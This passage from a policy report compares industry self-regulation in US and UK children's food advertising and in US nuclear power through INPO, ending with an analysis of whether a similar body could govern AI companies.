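The 2013 sample cannot show whether the uniform criteria worked, because members had until the end of that year to adopt them. Later evidence suggests they helped only a little. *FACTS 2017 Conclusions* (2017), from the UConn Rudd Center, a university research centre on food policy, judged that most products the criteria allowed did not support a diet in line with the 2015 federal guidelines.

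In 2018 the members agreed to stricter criteria, which took effect in January 2020. About 40% of the foods on the Council's list of approved products did not meet them, according to New Food's *Nutrition criteria re foods advertised to children to be strengthened*. The companies adopted these demanding criteria several years after the government had given up on its proposal, which counts against the view that they acted only to avoid a threat.

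Jensen, Fleming-Milici and Harris (2023), in *Are U.S. food and beverage companies now advertising healthy products to children*, compared the approved lists of 2017 and 2020 and checked what companies advertised on children's channels in 2021. Yogurts and snacks had improved, with less sugar and fewer calories by weight, but cereals had not. The median sugar content of cereals was 31.3 grams per 100 grams in 2017 and 30.8 grams in 2020, or a little over 9 grams in a 30-gram bowl.

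Companies also advertised the less healthy products on their lists. Yogurts made up 53% of the approved foods but only about 2% of the food and drink advertisements that children aged 6 to 11 saw on these channels. Cereals made up 13% of the approved foods and 43% of the advertisements. A company could therefore make its list healthier by adding yogurts without showing children more yogurt advertisements. The data exclude restaurants such as McDonald's and Burger King.

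The researchers scored each food from 0 to 100 on a scale based on a British government model. In the UK, a food that scores 62 or less is too unhealthy to advertise to children. Among the foods that the American industry had approved as "healthier", those that companies advertised had a median score of 47, while those they did not advertise had a median of 72. More than half of the approved foods that American children saw advertised would therefore have failed the British test.

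Advertising by non-members was a further problem. Sweets accounted for 12% of the advertisements children saw on these channels, and nearly all of those came from companies outside the initiative.

### The UK's separate writers and judges

The UK's advertising industry also writes its own code, but it does not have the final say on what the code means. The Committee of Advertising Practice, whose members represent advertisers, agencies and media companies, writes the rules for print, posters and the internet. A sister committee writes those for television and radio under a contract with the communications regulator Ofcom, which must approve changes. The Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), which the industry set up in 1962, rules on complaints under both codes. Two thirds of its council members have no ties to advertising.

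The industry funds the system through a voluntary levy of 0.1% on the cost of most advertising space, so an advertiser that spends £1 million contributes £1,000. Separate bodies collect the money and do not tell the ASA who has paid. Because the ASA does not know which advertisers pay, an advertiser cannot threaten to withhold its money over a ruling, as a member of a trade association could. This arrangement is similar to the central fund that paid the pollution auditors in Gujarat. The industry as a whole could still stop funding the ASA, but that would give the government an obvious reason to step in.

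The ASA cannot fine anyone. It publishes its rulings, with the advertiser's arguments and its own reasons, and tells the advertiser to withdraw or change the advert. If a company refuses, the ASA can ask newspapers, poster companies and search engines to stop carrying that company's adverts. This pressure also works on companies that never agreed to the code, because they still need somewhere to advertise. The American initiative has no such power over non-members, and the television networks play no part in it.

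The law supports the ASA more strongly in some areas than in others. Broadcasters must follow its rulings as a condition of their licences, and Ofcom can fine them. The ASA can refer misleading adverts to trading standards officers, and since April 2025 the Competition and Markets Authority has been able to fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover for misleading consumers. But until 2026 no law backed the rules on advertising unhealthy food to children online or on posters.

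### Who is a children's storybook for?

Those rules on food date from July 2017. They ban adverts for food high in fat, salt or sugar from media aimed at under-16s, and from any other medium in which under-16s make up more than a quarter of the audience. The committee adopted the government's model for defining unhealthy food rather than writing its own definition, but it left the ASA to decide when an advert was "directed at" children.

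In July 2018 the ASA ruled on *The Tale of the Great Easter Bunny*, a storybook that the chocolate maker Cadbury offered for download on its website with an activity pack. Cadbury's owner, Mondelez, argued that the material was for parents, who would choose whether to read it with their children. The ASA accepted that adults would do the downloading but ruled that a story and activities made for young children were directed at children, and told the company not to use them again in that form.

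In its 2011 submission, the Council of Better Business Bureaus had taken a position much closer to Mondelez's, arguing that packaging that appeals to children is not the same as marketing directed at them, because parents do most of the shopping. It had a point, since a cartoon on a bag of frozen vegetables may be there to help a parent. But companies in the United States could write that interpretation into their own promises, while a company in the UK had to persuade a council on which the industry was in the minority.

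The thresholds differ as well. Suppose a third of a website's visitors are children under 12. In 2011 most American members could have advertised any food there, because they counted a medium as child-directed only if children made up at least 35% of the audience. The British rule of 2017 would have restricted which foods they could advertise there, because the share of children was above its threshold.

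### Who interprets, who complains and what a breach costs

| | American initiative | British system |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the standard | Member companies' nutritionists, with programme staff | Industry committees; a government model defines unhealthy food |
| Who interprets it | Programme staff, who approve each company's promise and check compliance | The ASA, with a two-thirds independent council |
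| Whom it covers | Companies that join | All advertisers |
| Who can complain | Anyone can write in, but only to say that a member has broken its promise | Anyone, including rivals and campaigners, free of charge |
| What a breach costs | A warning, then possible expulsion and a report to the FTC | A published ruling and loss of the advert; sometimes loss of advertising space or action by a regulator |

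The initiative now has 21 members, according to *Children's Food & Beverage Advertising Initiative (CFBAI)*, a page from BBB National Programs, which now runs it. Expulsion could embarrass a company, but the penalty has had little use so far, because researchers found that members complied fully. The main difficulty is that a parent who thinks Froot Loops are unhealthy has no rule to cite if the cereal meets the criteria. A British parent can at least argue about the meaning of words such as "directed at" and receive a reasoned answer.

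The ASA often rules after a campaign has ended, so a company can comply by withdrawing an advert it no longer needs. The ASA uses software to scan millions of online adverts, which makes it less dependent on complaints, but it cannot impose a penalty that reflects what the campaign earned.

Independent judges also cannot strengthen a code beyond its text. Ofcom, not the industry, decided in 2007 to ban adverts for unhealthy food from children's television. By 2009 children were seeing 37% fewer television adverts for such food than in 2005, according to Ofcom's review. The industry committee extended comparable rules to the internet and other media only ten years after Ofcom's decision. The clearest measured improvement came from a regulator's rule, which the ASA applied.

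Parliament eventually decided that the industry's rules on food were not enough. Since 5 January 2026, British law has banned adverts for less healthy food on television before 9 p.m. and in paid online advertising at any hour. The ASA handles everyday enforcement, with Ofcom as the backup regulator.

Early in 2025, before the new law took effect, the ASA said that the law's ban might cover adverts that showed a brand but no particular product, if viewers would associate the brand with less healthy food. Advertisers had expected to remain free to promote their brands, and they objected. They did not change the ASA's interpretation, but they persuaded the government to postpone the ban from October 2025 to January 2026 and write an explicit exemption for brand advertising.

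## Nuclear power: the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the American nuclear industry's self-regulatory body, inspects every nuclear power plant in the country whether or not anyone has complained, whereas the ASA judges adverts that have already appeared. Advocates of self-regulation cite INPO as a success more often than any other case, and several have proposed it as a model for AI. For example, *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) draws lessons from nuclear power and aviation for the Frontier Model Forum.

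In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. President Carter's panel on the accident recommended a new industry body, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). The utilities founded INPO that December, fearing that another accident anywhere could end nuclear power for all of them. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* draws on well over a hundred interviews to describe how poor safety practices were before the accident and how INPO changed them.

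### How the institute works

INPO has 22 members, and every company with a licence to build or run a commercial nuclear plant in the United States has belonged continuously. It has 300 staff and borrows about 60 more people from the industry, according to *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026).

The nuclear industry helped write INPO's standards, called performance objectives and criteria, and then committed itself to meeting them, according to the *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator. But "INPO decides", according to a slide presentation published by CSIS, a Washington think tank. An operator can argue for a lax standard but has no veto, unlike a signatory in a forum that works by consensus. Utility executives sit on INPO's board, though, so they could restrain it if they acted together.

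An inspection team usually has about 20 members, some of them from other companies' plants. They watch staff at work, compare what they see with the criteria, and discuss the findings with the utility's chief executive. Ho Nieh, who chairs the NRC, calls the process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does" (Camacho, 2026, *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*).

INPO then gives the plant a score, currently from 1 (best) to 4. It presents every plant's score at a conference of utility chief executives, according to the Oil & Gas Journal. Responsible Care's chief executives also met to compare progress, but for years they compared what each company had reported about itself, whereas INPO's scores come from people outside the company.

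Bad grades can also cost money. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) is a mutual insurer, owned by its policyholders. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025), a utility must belong to INPO to buy a NEIL policy, and NEIL uses INPO's inspections to help set premiums. Because the owners share NEIL's losses, each has a financial reason to want the others' plants fixed. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, notes that the Three Mile Island accident happened even though a non-mutual insurer already covered operators' liability. He takes this as a sign that mutuals are better at policing their members, though one accident is weak evidence.

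### Peach Bottom

Philadelphia Electric ran the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, which it owned jointly with other utilities. On 11 January 1988 INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote to the company's board with a history of INPO's warnings. The company's chief operating officer forwarded the letter to the NRC (Austin 1988). The letter can be used to compare what INPO and the regulator each did.

| Date | INPO | NRC |
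|---|---|---|
| December 1984 | Finds declining performance and tells the two top executives | |
| January 1986 | Gives the plant its lowest rating, 5 on the scale of the time | |
| April 1986 | Pate meets the two executives privately | |
| June 1986 | | Publishes a critical report; a senior official writes to the chief executive |
| November 1986 | Raises the rating to 4 | The chairman meets the chief executive privately |
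| March 1987 | | Orders the plant to shut down |
| August 1987 | Pate tells a board committee that the company's approach has not changed | Questions the company's recovery plan |
| September 1987 | Lowers the rating to 5 again | Rejects the company's claim that the problems were confined to the plant |

INPO had known of serious problems for more than two years before the shutdown, and its warnings had not solved them. Its inspectors also missed the worst behaviour, which scheduled inspections are unlikely to reveal. In late 1986 the company hired six General Electric engineers to make the operators more professional. The engineers told the company's managers what the operators were doing and, when that failed, told the NRC. The NRC (1988) confirmed that sleeping on duty was widespread and that supervisors knew. In the company's own interviews, which INPO saw only after Pate insisted, one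 person described a time when everybody in the control room was asleep, and others described video games and rubber-band fights.

The NRC, unlike INPO, could order a plant to shut down. Its order kept the plant closed for two years, which cost Philadelphia Electric about $250 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*. That sum included the company's share of a $1.25 million fine, the largest the NRC had ever imposed. Even the whole fine equaled only half a percent of the total, so losing permission to run the plant punished the company far more than the fine did.

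Pate used the shutdown to press for changes at the top. The company had blamed its operators and reorganised its managers. He warned the board that its plan might well satisfy the NRC without curing the underlying problem, a defensive culture at head office. The operators' conduct, he wrote, was "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". But operators and plant managers had lost their posts, while nobody at head office appeared to have been held accountable. He also asked the company to give copies of the letter to its insurer, NEIL, as well as to the plant's co-owners and the NRC. Earlier criticism had been private, and the executives had been able to brush it aside for three years.

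Citing Rees, Trout writes that INPO orchestrated the firing of the chief executive and the chief operating officer by leaking damaging information to the NRC. The letter suggests that INPO acted more openly. Pate asked the company to hand over the information, and Austin, one of the two executives, did so.

INPO probably deserves credit for directing attention to the executives, but the NRC was also turning its attention to them. The NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988) listed corporate management's failure to find and correct the problem among the reasons for the shutdown. Peach Bottom is therefore good evidence that peer pressure can work once a regulator has closed a plant, but it also suggests that peer pressure may achieve little before then.

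### What improved, and why

American reactors have become much more reliable. By the industry's own count, a typical reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in 1980 and fewer than one by 2000. Over the same period, reactors' output rose from about 56% to about 88% of the maximum possible. In 2022 the NRC placed 91 reactors in its highest safety category and two in the second.

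No American power reactor has melted down since 1979, but this is weaker evidence of improvement than it sounds. Up to then, the country's commercial water-cooled reactors had run for roughly 500 years in total, with one meltdown. (Fermi 1, a small sodium-cooled power reactor in Michigan, had also partly melted in 1966.) At that rate, 100 reactors running for 47 years would have had about nine more meltdowns, so having none suggests a large improvement. But one accident is a poor basis for estimating a rate. If the true rate had been ten times lower all along, there would have been a 39% chance of no further meltdowns. There have also been near misses. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten almost through the reactor's steel lid, which neither the NRC's inspectors nor INPO's had noticed.

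The fall in shutdowns is more convincing, because shutdowns were common enough to count, but its cause is harder to identify. The NRC has had full-time resident inspectors at every plant since 1978 (*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, 2026), and it wrote many new rules after Three Mile Island. Operators gained experience with reactors that had been fairly new in 1979. From the 1990s, some utilities also had to sell their electricity in competitive markets, where each day of shutdown cost them income.

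Every nuclear operator joined INPO, so researchers cannot compare members with non-members, as they could for Responsible Care in the chemical industry. The closest thing to an estimate of INPO's effects is a 1998 study at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which Camacho describes. It modelled those effects and found fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. Such a model depends on assumptions about what would have happened without INPO, and it measures reliability more directly than safety.

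The NRC plans fewer inspections, which Nieh has defended by pointing to the industry's own strong safety culture. This change may provide better evidence of INPO's effect. Performance should hold up if INPO was responsible for most of the improvement, but it may slip if the regulator was. INPO and the NRC already work so closely that they jointly prepared the country's latest report on nuclear safety, the NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026).

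### Results the public cannot see

INPO does not publish its scores or inspection reports, and its leaders regard this as part of its method. James Ellis, a former head of INPO, lists confidentiality among its tools for holding members to account, along with tough language, numerical grades and insurance rates. Confidentiality is sensible because a manager who expects a problem to be reported in the newspaper has a strong motive to hide it from inspectors.

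Under this arrangement, people who lived near Peach Bottom had no right to know how INPO rated the plant. INPO gave it the lowest rating in January 1986 and told the company's executives, but the plant kept running for almost 15 months. Campaigners have tried to get some of INPO's files released. In 1992 a federal appeals court ruled against one group, the Critical Mass Energy Project, and let the NRC withhold safety reports that INPO had given it voluntarily.

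Keeping the scores secret also protects INPO from scrutiny. If researchers had the scores, they could check whether badly rated plants later improved more than the industry overall. That would be one of the few ways to measure INPO's effect. INPO could publish each year's spread of scores without naming any plant.

### Would it work for AI companies?

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews papers that compare AI with nuclear technology and describes those on domestic safety regulation as "quite optimistic". Whether that optimism is justified depends on how far AI companies share the conditions that helped INPO.

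The AI and nuclear industries are most alike in the danger of a shared disaster. Bhardwaj argued in *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* (October 2026) that the largest AI companies increasingly understand that they are hostages of one another. An anonymous expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, expected developers to want to avoid "an AI Three Mile Island" and suggested that they form a mutual insurer and police each other through it. If six developers shared losses equally and one caused $6 billion in insured damage, each would pay $1 billion, so each would want to inspect the others beforehand.

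So far, though, AI companies have suffered less from each other's mistakes than nuclear operators have. After the 2011 Fukushima accident, Japan shut down nearly all its reactors for several years, including undamaged ones. The AI breaches of July 2026 led to the White House accord, but no government has shut down the models of an uninvolved company. Trout also expects some developers to free-ride on their competitors' caution.

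INPO covers everyone who could cause an accident at an American nuclear plant, because nobody may run a reactor without a licence. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that an AI industry body could not reach a company that stayed out, or people who run or retrain downloadable models themselves. This limits the apparent advantage of the White House accord having only six signatories, compared with INPO's 22 members.

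INPO now has a milder version of this problem. Of nine companies in a government pilot programme for new reactors, only one takes part in INPO's programme for reactor suppliers, according to Camacho. Many of the start-ups come from Silicon Valley, have never built a reactor and tend to see INPO as red tape. Others are more willing, and the American Nuclear Society's *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO* reports that one joined this year.

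Competition is the biggest difference between the two industries. In the 1980s most American utilities were regional monopolies, and state regulators usually let them recover their costs from customers, so Philadelphia Electric lost nothing if a plant in Georgia copied its procedures. AI companies sell similar products to the same customers, and Trout concludes that "competition is driving a race to the bottom". He cites a survey in which 70% of machine-learning researchers thought safety research should have a higher priority. Their opinion is consistent with his conclusion but does not prove that competition is the cause.

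Nuclear operators also had a direct financial reason to run their plants safely. INPO's Jeff Place told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million, so a well-run plant is both safer and more profitable. By contrast, an AI company that finds a dangerous ability in a new model may have to delay the release and lose sales. Responsible Care had the same weakness, because its members gained little by cutting pollution.

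The last condition is a strong regulator. Trout cites Gunningham and Rees, who argue that a constant threat of stricter regulation keeps the nuclear industry's self-regulation going. The American commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill considered INPO as a model for oil companies. It similarly concluded in *Changing Business as Usual* that the offshore industry would not reduce its risks enough without effective government oversight, but that oversight alone would not be enough either.

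In Europe the AI Office can restrict a dangerous model, but the United States has no equivalent of the NRC for AI. The heads of three leading developers have proposed different bodies, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants a federal agency with the power, from its first day, to block a release. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind prefers an industry-funded body under federal oversight, like FINRA, with reviews that start out voluntary. Sam Altman of OpenAI has called for an American-led international forum that would certify companies and countries. Only Amodei's proposal would pair an AI version of INPO with a regulator like the NRC, which closed Peach Bottom.

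Even with a strong regulator, inspectors of AI companies would not have a clear idea of what to look for. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026) write that there is "no settled science of frontier assessment" and that outside evaluators see only what each company chooses to show them, one release at a time. INPO's inspectors could compare Peach Bottom with dozens of similar plants, and nobody disputed that operators should be awake, but two inspectors of an AI company might well disagree about whether it had tested a model enough. Nguyen and colleagues recommend funding the safety standards entirely from outside the industry, and tying the companies' funding of evaluations to guaranteed access, including to unreleased models.
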